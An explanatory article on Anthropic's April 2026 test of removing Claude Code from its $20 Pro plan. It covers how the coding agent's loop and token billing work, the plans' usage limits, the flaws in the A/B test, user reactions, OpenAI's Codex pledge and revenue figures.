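# Anthropic's April 2026 test of removing Claude Code from its $20 Pro plan

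## Claude Code, Anthropic's paid plans and how their limits work

On 21 April 2026, Anthropic removed its coding agent, Claude Code, from the features listed for the $20-a-month Pro plan on its pricing and help pages. This left Claude Code only on Max plans, which cost $100 or more a month. Amol Avasare, the company's head of growth, said the change was a test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and did not affect existing Pro and Max subscribers. Anthropic restored the pages within hours, while the software developer Simon Willison was still writing about the change in *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?* (2026).

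### What Claude Code does with a task

Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI model that uses tools to work through a programming task in many steps with little supervision. An ordinary chatbot can suggest a fix for a bug, but the programmer has to paste it into the project and test it. Claude Code can do both itself, because it reads and edits the project's files and runs commands on the user's computer. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a loop of gathering context, acting and checking the result, which repeats until the task is complete or the user interrupts.

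The documentation that Anthropic publishes for developers includes a small example. The user types an instruction to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a file of login code. (Tests are short programs that check whether the code behaves as it should.) The work then takes four turns, a turn being one pass through the loop:

1. The model requests a run of the tests. Claude Code runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
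2. The model requests the contents of auth.ts and of the file that holds its tests, and Claude Code returns both.
3. The model edits auth.ts and has the tests run again. All three pass.
4. The model writes a one-line reply to the user. Because it requests no further tool, the loop ends.

Here the first edit worked. When an edit fails, the model gets the new error output, changes the file again and reruns the tests, and this cycle can repeat. Anthropic estimates that a question about which files are in a folder takes two or three turns. Reworking a login module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls.

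The model retains nothing between requests, so Claude Code resends the whole conversation each time, as Anthropic explains. Each request includes the standing instructions, the project notes, and every earlier message and tool result, with the newest material at the end. In the example, the model read two files on the second turn, and Claude Code sends them again on the third and fourth.

AI companies measure this traffic in tokens, units of text often a few characters long. If the first request of a session holds 10,000 tokens and each turn adds 2,000, the twentieth request holds 48,000 tokens, and the twenty requests together total 580,000, more than ten times the distinct text in the conversation. Anthropic reduces the effect by caching, which lets its servers reuse recently processed text at a lower charge. Even so, one instruction to a coding agent can use far more computing power than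 one question to a chatbot, and the user has little idea beforehand how much it will use.

### Paying by the token and paying by the month

Developers can pay for Claude Code through Anthropic's API, the interface through which outside programs send requests to its models. Billing is usage-based, so the charge depends on the tokens consumed. The API list price is the published price per million tokens, which is higher for output (everything the model writes) than for input (everything sent to the model). In early 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* page listed the mid-range model Sonnet 4.5 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, and the stronger Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. Sonnet's input rate doubled for requests above 200,000 tokens, so very long conversations cost more per token.

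A subscription has a fixed monthly price, however much the subscriber uses within the limits. The software is the same under a subscription and under API billing, and the login determines which one applies. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with your Pro, Max, or Ultra plan* warns that if a computer has an API key stored in a particular setting, Claude Code uses the key, and the owner pays API charges on top of a subscription that would have covered the work.

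When an agent spends an afternoon on a bug, an API customer pays for every turn. A subscriber pays nothing extra, and Anthropic covers the cost until the subscriber reaches a usage limit, which caps use within a five-hour window or a week. The subscriber can then wait for the limit to reset, move to a larger plan or continue at API rates. Subscribers who continue at API rates can now use either a separate API account or usage credits, a balance from which Anthropic deducts further use at its standard API prices.

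### How Claude Code came into the plans

Anthropic launched the Max plan on 9 April 2025 at $100 or $200 a month, with five or 20 times the usage of Pro, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Offers $200 Monthly Chatbot Subscription* (2025). The plan was for heavy users of the chatbot. PPC Land's *Anthropic launches new Max plan for Claude AI* listed its benefits as more usage, higher output limits and priority access to new features, and did not mention Claude Code.

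Anthropic added Claude Code to its Max plans in May 2025. The Tech Outlook reported that subscribers could expect to complete 10 to 20 coding tasks every five hours on the $100 plan and 40 to 80 on the $200 plan. Anthropic counted prompts instead of tasks in *Using Claude Code with your Max Plan*, a help page from that spring, and put the figures at 50 to 200 and 200 to 800. Chats with Claude and work in Claude Code counted toward the same allowance, and still do.

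Anthropic then added Claude Code to Pro. Blockchain.News' *Claude Code Now Available in Anthropic's Pro Plan* (2025) dates the announcement to 4 June, and The Decoder's *Claude Pro gains three new features for coding, integration, and research tasks* reported that subscribers paid nothing extra. Anthropic's product page, *Your code's new collaborator*, recommended Pro for "short coding sprints in smaller codebases". Anthropic's *Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max Plan* said that Pro suited light work on projects of typically under 1,000 lines of code, allowed about 10 to 40 prompts every five hours, and did not include access in Claude Code to Opus 4, the strongest model at the time.

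According to the same help page, a Pro subscriber could send about 45 chat messages or 10 to 40 Claude Code prompts in five hours, so an average coding prompt used up to about four and a half times as much of the allowance as a chat message. On Max, Opus 4 used up the limits about five times as fast as Sonnet 4, and its API list price was also five times as high ($15 against $3 per million input tokens). Anthropic did not publish a formula for the limits, but the match suggests that it weighted usage by something close to list price.

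Anthropic added the weekly limits two months after Pro gained Claude Code. It announced them in July 2025 in an email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe, a user of the forum Hacker News, posted in full in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*. The existing five-hour limit would stay, and from 28 August there would also be two weekly limits, one on all usage and one on Opus 4 alone. Anthropic expected the change to affect fewer than 5% of users. It said that some subscribers broke its rules by sharing accounts or selling access, and that some ran Claude in the background at all hours, which left less capacity for everyone else.

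A five-hour limit does little to restrict round-the-clock use. A week has room for 33 full five-hour windows, and a person will fill only a few of them, but an agent left running can fill them all. Sharing an account across time zones has the same effect. The weekly cap limited Anthropic's potential cost per subscription more tightly than the five-hour limit had.

Some people who replied to thebestmoshe's post disliked the new limit even though they expected never to reach it. One pointed out that running out would now mean days without a tool he had come to rely on. Others complained that they could not see how much of their allowance remained and so used less than they had paid for. Anthropic's help page directed subscribers to a status command for checking what was left, but either these users did not know about it or it did not show enough information.

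Anthropic did not introduce Claude Code for Team and Enterprise customers until 20 August 2025, when it became available through a more expensive "premium" seat, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. A later edition of the *Release notes* records that Anthropic extended it to standard seats on the Team plan in January 2026. Until the spring of 2026, every change to who could use Claude Code had widened access, and Anthropic had restricted only how much each subscriber could use.

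### The plans in early April 2026

Just before the test, individuals could choose among four plans. The prices below come from Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan*. The prompt estimates date from mid-2025, so they are more reliable for comparing the plans' relative limits than for judging how many prompts a subscriber would have got in April 2026.

| Plan | Price | Usage per five-hour session | Claude Code prompts per five hours (mid-2025 estimate) | Claude Code included |
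|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Limited | None | No |
| Pro | $20 a month or $200 a year | More than Free | 10–40 | Yes |
| Max 5x | $100 a month | 5 times Pro | 50–200 | Yes |
| Max 20x | $200 a month | 20 times Pro | 200–800 | Yes |

Anthropic offered individuals nothing between $20 and $100. There was no ambiguity about Pro at this point. In March 2026 Anthropic's *Claude Code Guest Passes* promised newcomers a free week of the Pro plan, "which includes Claude Code". The newsletter Where's Your Ed At found an archived help page of 10 April that still bore a title about using Claude Code with a "Pro or Max plan". (Anthropic has since renamed the two Max plans, and the current page, Anthropic's *Plans & pricing*, has them as Max and Ultra.)

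### How the two limits work together

Every paid individual plan had both a five-hour limit and a weekly limit in April 2026. Anthropic's *Understanding usage and length limits* likens a usage limit to a "conversation budget". A subscriber in effect has two of these budgets, and usage counts against both at once. According to Anthropic's help pages for government accounts, which work the same way, the five-hour limit restricts short bursts of use, the seven-day limit restricts total use over the week, and each resets on its own schedule.

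A Pro subscriber who starts a large job on Monday morning might exhaust the five-hour limit by eleven o'clock. She can continue when that window resets, but the morning's work also counts against her weekly allowance. If similar sessions use up that allowance by Thursday, she has to wait for the weekly reset, even if her five-hour window has already reset. The weekly reset comes at a fixed time, according to Anthropic's *What is the Pro plan?*

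The names Max 5x and Max 20x refer only to the five-hour limit. Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* lists five or 20 times Pro's usage "per session". When the weekly limits began, Anthropic told most Max 5x subscribers to expect 140 to 280 hours a week with Sonnet 4 and 15 to 35 with Opus 4. For Max 20x the figures were 240 to 480 hours and 24 to 40, as VentureBeat's *Anthropic throttles Claude rate limits, devs call foul* reported. For twice the price, the $200 plan gave four times the $100 plan's usage in a session but only about 1.7 times its Sonnet hours in a week. Some of these figures exceed the 168 hours in a week, so they make sense only if sessions running side by side each count separately.

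None of these numbers was guaranteed. How much a subscriber could do within an allowance depended on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of the files. In *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage*, Anthropic also reserved the right to impose further caps "at our discretion" to manage capacity, and it used that discretion in March 2026 to tighten the five-hour limit at peak hours. Subscribers were therefore buying a multiple of a quantity that Anthropic could change. The list of features was firmer, and it included Claude Code until April 2026.

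### Claude Cowork, the agent that stayed on Pro

The Pro plan also had a second agent, Claude Cowork, which does office work instead of programming. Anthropic describes it on its *Max plan* page as working directly with a user's files, apps and browser, and as handling recurring tasks on a schedule. Pro subscribers with a Mac got a preview on 16 January 2026, and Anthropic released the finished product for macOS and Windows on 9 April, according to Releasebot's *Claude Apps Release Notes* (2026), less than two weeks before the test.

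The altered pricing table still included Cowork in Pro. Willison found this amusing because he regards Cowork as a rebranded Claude Code "wearing a less threatening hat". If he is right, a new customer in the test group would still have had a similar agent for non-programming work at $20 a month.

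## What Anthropic changed on 21 April 2026 and what it reversed

### The pages that changed

Late in the afternoon of 21 April, Anthropic changed the plan comparison grid on its pricing page. It replaced the check mark for Claude Code in the Pro column with a cross, which left the feature only on the two Max plans. Anthropic did not announce the change. Screenshots spread on Reddit, Hacker News and X, and Willison did not believe the first ones he saw.

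Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At, recorded the afternoon in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan* (2026). He found the cross on both the desktop and mobile versions of the page. He also found that Anthropic had cut the words "Pro or" from the title of its help article "Using Claude Code with your Pro or Max plan". This restored the title the article had in the spring of 2025, when Anthropic offered Claude Code to Max subscribers but not yet to Pro subscribers.

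Anthropic edited at least one more help article. Hacker News user JamesMcMinn pointed out that the article describing the Pro plan no longer mentioned Claude Code, while a copy from 20 April did. Claude Code also disappeared from the feature list on the Pro sign-up page, according to PCWorld's *Flat-rate AI plans are cracking* (2026).

Anthropic left other pages unchanged, so a buyer comparing its pages that afternoon could find conflicting information about whether the $20 plan included Claude Code. Willison noticed that Anthropic had not changed its help page on choosing a plan, which was his first Google result. The Claude Code product page still listed the tool as part of Pro, with access to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. One customer who asked Anthropic's support chatbot about the cross was told that Pro did include Claude Code and that the pricing page listed it.

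Screenshots are easy to fake, but archived copies establish most of what the public pages showed. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, saves dated copies of web pages. Willison found that its copy of the pricing page from the previous day had the check mark, and that it had already saved the new version too. Its copies of the help articles from 10 and 20 April show the earlier wording. But the Archive's software visits pages without logging in, so its copies cannot show what Anthropic offered customers with accounts, or whether Claude Code would have worked for them.

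Claude Code still worked for existing Pro subscribers. Zitron heard from Pro users who could open it in the web app and on the command line while the pricing page marked it with a cross.

### What Amol Avasare said

Avasare gave the first explanation, on his X account rather than through the company's channels. He described the change as a small test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and said it did not affect current subscribers.

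Avasare explained that Anthropic had designed Max for heavy chatbot use, before it added Claude Code and Cowork, and that subscribers now ran agents that worked for hours. Each subscriber was using Claude far more than before. Anthropic had responded with weekly caps and tighter limits at peak times, but he wrote that "our current plans weren't built for this." He said the company was looking at options and did not yet know which it would choose.

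Most of this history is about Max, although the test removed a feature from Pro. Use presumably grew on both plans, but Avasare did not say why Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from the cheaper plan instead of lowering its limit or raising its price.

Avasare also promised that if Anthropic's eventual decision affected existing subscribers, they would get "plenty of notice" and would hear of it from the company instead of from a screenshot. Techzine, a Dutch technology site, reported this more broadly, as a commitment to make no future changes without prior notice. Avasare's promise did not cover new customers or tests run before that decision.

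heise's *Anthropic is temporarily removing Claude Code from the Pro tariff* noted that Avasare had not said whether the 2% would get access to Claude Code at all, and Anthropic had not answered heise's query when the article appeared. Zitron thought Avasare's explanation made little sense, since Anthropic had changed the website and the help articles for everyone. He wrote that Avasare did not respond when people pressed him on this.

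Avasare answered the point in a later post, which Willison added to his article as an update. He wrote that it "was a mistake that the logged-out landing page and docs were updated". He said this was understandably confusing for the 98% who were not part of the experiment, and that Anthropic had reversed both changes. The Decoder's *Anthropic manager hints that Pro and Max plans are outgrown* described this as an apology for the confusion. Avasare admitted a mistake in where Anthropic had displayed the offer, but did not say that testing it had been wrong.

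By then the check mark was back. Willison found no official notice of that change either, and Zitron says the time of the reversal is unknown.

### How a test of this kind normally works

Instead of asking customers about an offer, a company can run an A/B test to see how they respond to it, because customers may say one thing about a price and do another. The company randomly assigns customers to a test group, which gets the new offer, or a control group, which gets the existing one. Random assignment should make the groups alike in income, profession and everything else that affects buying, so if they buy differently, the offer is the likely cause.

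The test offer in this case would be a Pro plan without Claude Code. Testing it on 2% of new customers limits the damage if the offer is bad, because the other 98% never see it. Anthropic has not published what it measured, but it probably tracked how many people in each group subscribed, which plan they chose and how long they stayed.

The difference in price between the two plans shows why a company might try something so unpopular. Suppose 100 people would each have paid $20 a month for Pro, or $2,000 in total. If Anthropic withholds Claude Code and 20 of them buy the $100 plan instead, they also bring in $2,000, so revenue holds steady even if the other 80 buy nothing. Nobody can deduce whether the real share is 5 in 100 or 30 in 100, and an experiment is a reasonable way to find out.

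The comparison is meaningful only if each group sees only its own offer, which is hard to ensure when a sale begins on a public page. *Managing experiments with logged-out and logged-in end users*, a guide from the experiment software company LaunchDarkly, gives the example of a shop that compares a one-click checkout with a two-click checkout. Some shoppers have logged in and others buy as guests. The site can usually recognise only a shopper's browser until they log in, when it can recognise their account. If it assigns a group by browser and then again by account, the same person may see both versions.

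A company can avoid this by leaving the public page unchanged and showing the new offer only after a person has created an account. Avasare's second post suggests that Anthropic meant to do that, because he said the logged-out page and the documents should not have changed.

### What the public pages did to the comparison

Once the public grid showed a cross for Claude Code under Pro, people in the control group could also see the test offer. Some of them would have left without creating an account and never learned that Pro still included Claude Code for them.

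To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 100,000 people create accounts and Anthropic puts 2,000 of them in the test group. In a group that size, 100 people would buy Pro under the old offer, but 70 do under the new one. Chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by about ten in either direction, so a gap of 30 is too large to attribute to chance.

Suppose that half of the control group saw the cross first and that it put them off as much as it did the test group. The control group would then have 85 buyers per 2,000 instead of 100, while the test group would still have 70. The measured gap would be 15, half its true size, and a gap of that size could arise by chance about one time in ten. Anthropic would underestimate how much the new offer hurt sales, and might not be able to tell whether it had hurt them at all.

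Anthropic could have fixed part of this problem by excluding from the test's data everyone who signed up while the wrong page was live. The publicity was harder to correct for, because it kept influencing buyers after the check mark returned. Some people who had been about to subscribe may have waited to see what happened. Others had a reason to subscribe quickly, since Avasare had just promised notice to existing subscribers. OpenAI responded that its competing agent, Codex, would stay on its free and $20 plans, which gave undecided buyers an alternative.

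These reactions would have affected both groups, which an A/B test can tolerate if the effect is equal. But the publicity also changed what the offer meant to the test group. On 20 April, a newcomer who saw a Pro plan without Claude Code would probably have taken it for the normal plan and decided whether it was worth $20. A week later, the same newcomer might have known that 98% of customers got the tool for the same price. She could complain, open a second account in the hope of being put in the other group, or leave in annoyance. Her choice would then be little help in predicting how customers would behave if Anthropic removed Claude Code from Pro for everybody.

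After Anthropic restored the public page, every visitor saw Claude Code listed as part of Pro. If a test was still running, a customer assigned to the test group could read that, create an account and find a different offer. Whether this misled anyone depends on how clearly Anthropic described the reduced plan at the point of payment, which Avasare's posts did not cover.

### Whether the 2% figure can be right

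Willison did not believe the 2% figure, because everyone he had talked to was seeing the new grid and the Internet Archive had captured it too. The grid was plainly shown to more than 2% of visitors. If Anthropic had been showing it to a random 2%, the chance that five people picked independently would all see it would be less than one in 300 million.

A commenter under JamesMcMinn's post reported having the old pricing page open, with Claude Code included, and finding the tool gone after refreshing five minutes later. A well-built experiment keeps showing each visitor the same version, even after a refresh, so this also looks more like a new page reaching everyone than a test.

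Avasare's figure, however, was for sign-ups, not visitors. A subscriber's access to Claude Code depends on an entitlement, a record attached to the account that lists what the customer may use. A company can change its pricing page and its customers' entitlements separately, and Anthropic did so on 21 April. Existing Pro subscribers went on using Claude Code all afternoon while the pricing grid showed that they could not. Of the people who subscribed that day, 98% could also have had access.

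| Customer on 21 April | Public pricing grid | Claude Code on Pro, if Avasare's account is right | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing Pro subscriber | Not included | Yes | Pro users told Zitron that they still had it |
| New subscriber outside the test | Not included | Yes | None reported |
| New subscriber in the test | Not included | No, or only in part | New customers without access, in Techzine |

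The evidence for the middle row is weak. Techzine, drawing on Ars Technica, reported that new customers could not use the tool but did not say how many. Both a 2% test and a much larger one in its first hours would produce a handful of such customers. Checking the figure would have required asking a few dozen people who bought Pro that day whether Claude Code worked. If it failed for more than one or two of them, 2% would have been hard to defend. Neither Techzine nor Zitron reported such a count.

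In his second post, Avasare described the other 98% as people outside the experiment who had seen the page by mistake. That rules out Willison's suggestion that Anthropic planned to show the new grid to everyone, but only for long enough to cover 2% of sign-ups. Such a short test would have been possible, since 2% of a week is about three hours and 20 minutes.

The changes to the help articles are harder to explain as a mistake than the change to the grid. One wrong setting can show a test version of a web page to every visitor, but someone has to rewrite a help article, and Anthropic had rewritten at least two, including a title. Perhaps an employee knew that Claude Code was leaving Pro but not that this applied to only a few people, or Anthropic had prepared the text for a full removal and published it too early. The company may also have intended a wider change and reduced it to 2% when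 the complaints began, although Avasare gave that figure before Anthropic restored the pages, and existing subscribers' experience matches what he said about them. His account is consistent with everything on record, but he is the only source for the 2% figure.

### Restoring the pages did not end the test

Press reports tended to treat the reversal as a single event. The Decoder wrote that Anthropic had removed Claude Code from Pro for a few new customers and "reversed the move after public criticism", and Techzine wrote that it had "briefly tested" the removal. Both suggest that the experiment was over by the evening.

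In his second post, Avasare listed only the landing page and the documents as things Anthropic had reversed. He did not mention restoring Claude Code to anyone who had signed up without it. If changing the public pages was a mistake in carrying out the test, Anthropic could correct them and continue the test as planned. Willison drew the same conclusion and ended his update by asking whether the test was still running out of public view.

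Once the grid was back to normal, only customers in the test group could see a different offer, so outsiders had no easy way to detect the test. A new customer had no reason to suspect that other people's Pro plan was different. Archived copies had settled the argument over the grid, but they did not cover pages behind a login.

### The subscriber who lost Claude Code after seven days

Two weeks later, Anthropic appeared to be still experimenting. On 7 May, Gergely Orosz, a former engineering manager who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, reported in *The Pulse* (2026) that Anthropic had been removing Claude Code from "some paid accounts". The fuller text, which he later made free to read, described a developer on the $20 Pro plan who lost Claude Code that week, only days into the subscription, because it had turned out to be a seven-day trial. Orosz credited the evidence to Jaime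 Geiger and wrote that the same had happened to "some paying customers", without saying how many.

If the developer's access ended in the week before 7 May, after a full seven-day trial, they subscribed between about 23 and 30 April. By then Anthropic had restored the pricing page, and the public grid listed Claude Code under Pro. So either the April test was still running, or Anthropic had started a similar one.

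A seven-day trial does not quite match how people had understood the test. The cross in the grid meant no Claude Code at all, and the new customers in Techzine's report had no access from the start. Anthropic may have been comparing several reduced offers, which would fit Avasare's remark that it was looking at different options. It may also have softened the offer after the protests. Heise had noticed that Avasare never specified what the 2% would receive, so a trial would not contradict anything he said.

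An undated article, *Some Claude Pro Subscribers Seeing Claude Code as a 7-Day Trial*, also describes Pro subscribers who saw the tool labelled as a free trial while others still had it as a standard feature. It names no subscribers and links to no screenshots. The latest event it mentions is a funding round from early 2025, so it may not describe the spring of 2026.

The trial differed from Anthropic's guest passes, which also lasted seven days. A pass covered the whole Pro plan, so a guest who paid to continue after the free week would keep Claude Code. Orosz's developer was already paying for Pro and lost only Claude Code.

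Whether this broke Avasare's promise of notice depends on what the developer saw before paying. If the checkout page said that Claude Code came as a seven-day trial, the terms never changed and the trial had ended as stated. Orosz wrote that it "turned out to be" a trial, which suggests that the developer found out after paying, but he does not describe the checkout page.

Read literally, the promise did not apply in any case. The developer had probably joined after Avasare made it, as one of the new sign-ups Anthropic had said it was testing on, and the company had not yet settled on a new plan. That reading is hard to reconcile with the spirit of what he wrote, because someone who has paid for a month and used a tool for a week is an existing subscriber in the ordinary sense. The wider public also learned of the trial from a customer's evidence in a newsletter, much as it had learned of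 the cross from screenshots, and Avasare had said subscribers would not have to find out that way.

Anthropic does not appear to have announced when the test ended, how many people were in it or what it found. There also appears to be no public information about what happened to customers who signed up under the reduced offer, including whether they got Claude Code back without asking. The company's pricing page still listed the tool under Pro in late November 2026, so it did not adopt the tested offer for everyone. The test may have gone badly, the results may have been too unclear to use, or Anthropic may have found another way to limit the cost of serving $20 subscribers.

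## What users objected to and what the dispute cost Anthropic

### A cheapest plan at five times the price

Willison wrote the fullest criticism of the test, although he already paid $200 a month for Max and considered it well worth the money. He was concerned about people who relied on the $20 plan, most of whom would find $100 much harder to afford.

One developer on Hacker News was using Claude Code on a hobby project to learn what coding agents could do, and could not justify $100 a month for that. Another had started on Pro and moved to the $100 Max plan in less than a week, but would never have started at the higher price. If many customers start this way, Pro works as a paid trial, and removing Claude Code from it would lose Anthropic some future Max subscribers. Willison doubted that the tool's reputation was strong enough for Anthropic to do without that trial.

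The fivefold rise was in the price of the cheapest subscription that included Claude Code. The $100 plan also included five times Pro's usage per session, so someone who used all of it paid no more per unit of work. The increase was really fivefold only for people who seldom reached Pro's limits.

Those light users could still have paid by the token. The 20-request session described earlier used 580,000 input tokens, which would cost $1.74 at Sonnet 4.5's list price. If the model also wrote 20,000 tokens, the total would be about $2, so $20 would cover roughly ten such sessions a month, and more with caching. That might suit an occasional user, but a beginner on a fixed price doesn't risk an unexpected bill.

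### The lack of an announcement

Willison spent an hour trying to find out what had happened. He thought a tweet from an employee was the wrong way to announce such a change, and wrote that it had shaken his trust in Anthropic's openness about pricing.

Existing subscribers were in the same position until they saw Avasare's post. One Pro user on Hacker News still had Claude Code but could not tell whether Anthropic was letting existing customers keep it or the change had not yet reached all its systems.

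Companies routinely test prices and seldom announce it, since publicity would distort the result. Willison guessed that someone at Anthropic had proposed restricting Claude Code to Max, and that the idea was tested because, in a culture of testing, people try even bad ideas in case the result surprises them.

That defence is reasonable for an unannounced offer to 2% of new customers, but it does not apply to the public pricing page, which Avasare admitted Anthropic had changed by mistake. Once everyone could see the new pricing grid, staying silent no longer protected the experiment, and a short notice on the page could have told existing subscribers that they were unaffected.

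### Building skills and courses on Claude Code

Willison had written 105 posts teaching people to use Claude Code. The month before the test, he had taught a tutorial called "Coding agents for data analysis" at NICAR, a conference for data journalists. He would not teach that audience a course that depended on a $100 subscription. He wrote that if Codex had a free tier and Claude Code started at $100, he should switch to Codex so that he and his students used the same tool.

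He wanted Anthropic to regain his trust by firmly committing to keep Claude Code on the $20 plan. Avasare's promise of notice was little help to a teacher whose next students would mostly be new customers.

The harder it is to switch, the more a user stands to lose. Several developers on Hacker News thought switching was easy, and one pointed out that the Chinese models GLM and Kimi could run inside Claude Code. Much of what a person learns about describing a task and checking the result should carry over to another agent. Someone who has written a course has more to redo, including the installation instructions and exercises. If switching is easy for most people, this objection is weaker evidence of harm to users, but the commercial risk to Anthropic is greater.

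### Users outside high-salary countries

Willison added that the gap between $20 and $100 matters most outside high-salary countries. The change would raise the cost from 0.2% to 1% of income for someone who earns $10,000 a month, and from 2% to 10% for someone who earns $1,000. One Hacker News commenter favoured higher prices to separate serious users from dabblers, but conceded that they would hurt serious people in developing countries and young people starting out.

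For some of these users, $20 was already a lot. When OpenAI tightened the limits on its own $20 plan in August, many developers outside the United States complained that the price was a considerable expense and thought plans for models such as Alibaba's Qwen were better value, according to 智东西's *Codex恢复5小时限额，用户哀嚎* (2026), a Chinese report. Keeping Claude Code on Pro therefore preserved access for some people in poorer countries, though others would have needed a lower local price.

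### The case for letting Anthropic reprice

Others thought users should have expected something like this. The anderegg.ca blog post *LLM pricing has never made sense* (2026) pointed out that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said his company was losing money even on its $200 subscriptions. On Hacker News, a developer whose company was budgeting 10–20% of its engineering salary spend for tokens told $20 subscribers that they had no leverage.

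A company that loses money on a plan has to change something, and monthly subscribers have no obvious claim to the old price after their month ends. Existing subscribers kept Claude Code, so any who accused Anthropic of taking it from them were wrong. Existing subscribers still had reason to worry, because testing the change meant Anthropic was considering it.

The financial argument supports changing the plan, but not necessarily removing Claude Code from it. One Hacker News commenter thought a smaller allowance would also have been unpopular but would at least have let people choose to work within it. Anthropic could have limited its costs that way and kept Claude Code on the $20 plan.

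### OpenAI's pledge

Thibault Sottiaux, who led engineering on Codex, responded on X that Codex would stay on OpenAI's free plan and its $20 Plus plan. "We have the compute and efficient models to support it," he wrote. He promised to consult users well before any important change and reminded them that they could "vote with" their subscriptions. Willison thought Anthropic had given OpenAI a marketing opportunity.

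Sottiaux had an obvious interest in sharpening the contrast, but he had also committed OpenAI to something. His promise had no time limit, whereas two days before the test, the tool directory wyse.pages.dev's *Codex pricing, features, company info, and alternatives* (2026) had listed Codex on the free plan only "for a limited time".

OpenAI has kept the central part of Sottiaux's promise. In late November, OpenAI's *Using Codex with your ChatGPT plan* still listed Codex on every ChatGPT plan, including the free one. Free users do not get Codex Cloud, which runs tasks on OpenAI's computers instead of the user's own, but he had not promised them that.

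Sottiaux's assurance about compute has held up less well. OpenAI lifted the five-hour limit in July, then restored it for Plus users in August to reduce the load on its computers. 智东西 reported that some users reminded him he had recently said the company was not short of compute. In September, some paying customers could not reach the new GPT-6 Astra model at launch, according to IT之家's *GPT-6 Astra需求空前，OpenAI称必要时会暂停Pro新增订阅* (2026). *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that OpenAI then stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan, its most expensive, while it added capacity. Like Anthropic, OpenAI had run short of compute, but it kept Codex on its cheap plans.

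The promise to consult users is harder to judge. Sottiaux gave one day's notice that the five-hour limit would return, which is hardly "well ahead", although OpenAI had already described its removal as temporary. In November, OpenAI emailed users to say that it had been undercounting some Codex requests and that they would now reach their limits sooner. Gupta (2026), in *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*, noted that the email gave no figures. OpenAI did announce in advance that ChatGPT and Codex would share one allowance from December, but Keverenge (2026), in *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*, found that it had not disclosed the size of that allowance. Plus subscribers can therefore be sure that their $20 plan includes Codex, but not how much work it will do.

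### Whether customers left

Some customers cancelled. One Hacker News user said they had unsubscribed and planned to try Codex. Another cancelled but still had access until the end of the billing period, and hoped that others who cancelled would return if Anthropic reversed the change. Anthropic restored the page within hours, so some of these cancellations may never have cost it a payment.

The test was one of several reasons users had to leave that week. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reported cancellations by users angry about the tool's performance. On 23 April, two days after the test, Anthropic published its explanation of those faults and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Orosz wrote on 30 April of Anthropic's "speedrun to destroy trust", and listed the weakened product and bans on some companies alongside the price rises.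 Before the pricing page changed, one Hacker News user had already moved from the $200 plan to the $100 plan over quality, and then to Pro because Codex was working so well.

Anthropic had not published subscriber numbers, as Nolan noted, so outsiders could not compare cancellations before and after the test. The web-traffic company Similarweb estimated that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users by the end of February and was growing quickly in March, but those figures predate the test.

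OpenAI published more figures. The table combines Nolan's figure with those in three Chinese reports: 董's *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万*, 字母榜's *每天增长100万用户，Codex总算扬眉吐气了* (2026) and IT之家's September article.

| Date in 2026 | Users | Who is counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Under 1 million | Weekly Codex users | 董 |
| 23 April | 4 million | Active Codex users | Nolan |
| Early June | 5 million | Weekly Codex users | 董 |
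| 12 July | 6 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work users | 董 |
| 16 July | 9 million | Codex and ChatGPT Work users | 字母榜 |
| By 9 September | About 20 million | Weekly Codex users | IT之家 |

Codex grew rapidly, but its user figures show no surge after Anthropic's test to suggest that the dispute contributed. It gained more than 3 million users between February and 23 April, or at least 250,000 a week. Over the next six weeks or so, when people put off by the test would have been arriving, it gained about 1 million, or roughly 170,000 a week. This slowdown may not be real, because the figures are rounded and OpenAI may not have counted users the same way each time.

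The surge came in July, after OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the 9th. OpenAI also moved Codex into the ChatGPT desktop app, launched an agent for office tasks called ChatGPT Work, and lifted the five-hour limit. It then counted Codex and ChatGPT Work users together. 字母榜 objected that OpenAI had not explained what made a user "active", or how many were existing ChatGPT customers trying an agent for the first time. It is impossible to tell how many, if any, were former Claude subscribers.

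OpenAI kept trying to win over Anthropic's customers. In May, after Anthropic changed its rules for outside agent tools, Altman offered new business customers two free months of Codex, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Some critics of Anthropic's new rules said they were switching. Because they were objecting to the new rules, their departures cannot simply be attributed to the April test.

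### Why company revenue cannot settle it

Anthropic's revenue rose steeply throughout the dispute. Its annualized revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was $9 billion at the end of 2025, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in late May, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026). These totals rule out a general collapse in sales, but they would look much the same even if many $20 subscribers had left because of the test.

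If a million Pro subscribers had cancelled, which is far more than anyone has suggested, Anthropic would have lost $20 a month from each, or $240 million in annualized revenue. That is about 0.5% of the May total. Even if the $30 billion figure dates from 1 April, annualized revenue grew by an average of almost $300 million a day between then and 28 May, so less than one day's growth would have offset the loss.

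Patience put the enterprise share of Anthropic's revenue at about 80%. Willison explained in *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit* that by April, large companies were paying API list prices for Claude Code. When their engineers ran more agents, Anthropic's revenue rose even without new customers. Anthropic also counts as revenue the full amount that customers pay for Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, including the share those companies keep, so growth in those sales raises its reported revenue by more than it receives.

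Revenue also leaves out the cost of serving the people who left. If a Pro subscriber used more than $20 of computing power a month, their leaving would reduce Anthropic's revenue but increase its profit. It could still reduce later profit if the subscriber would have upgraded or brought in an employer as a customer.

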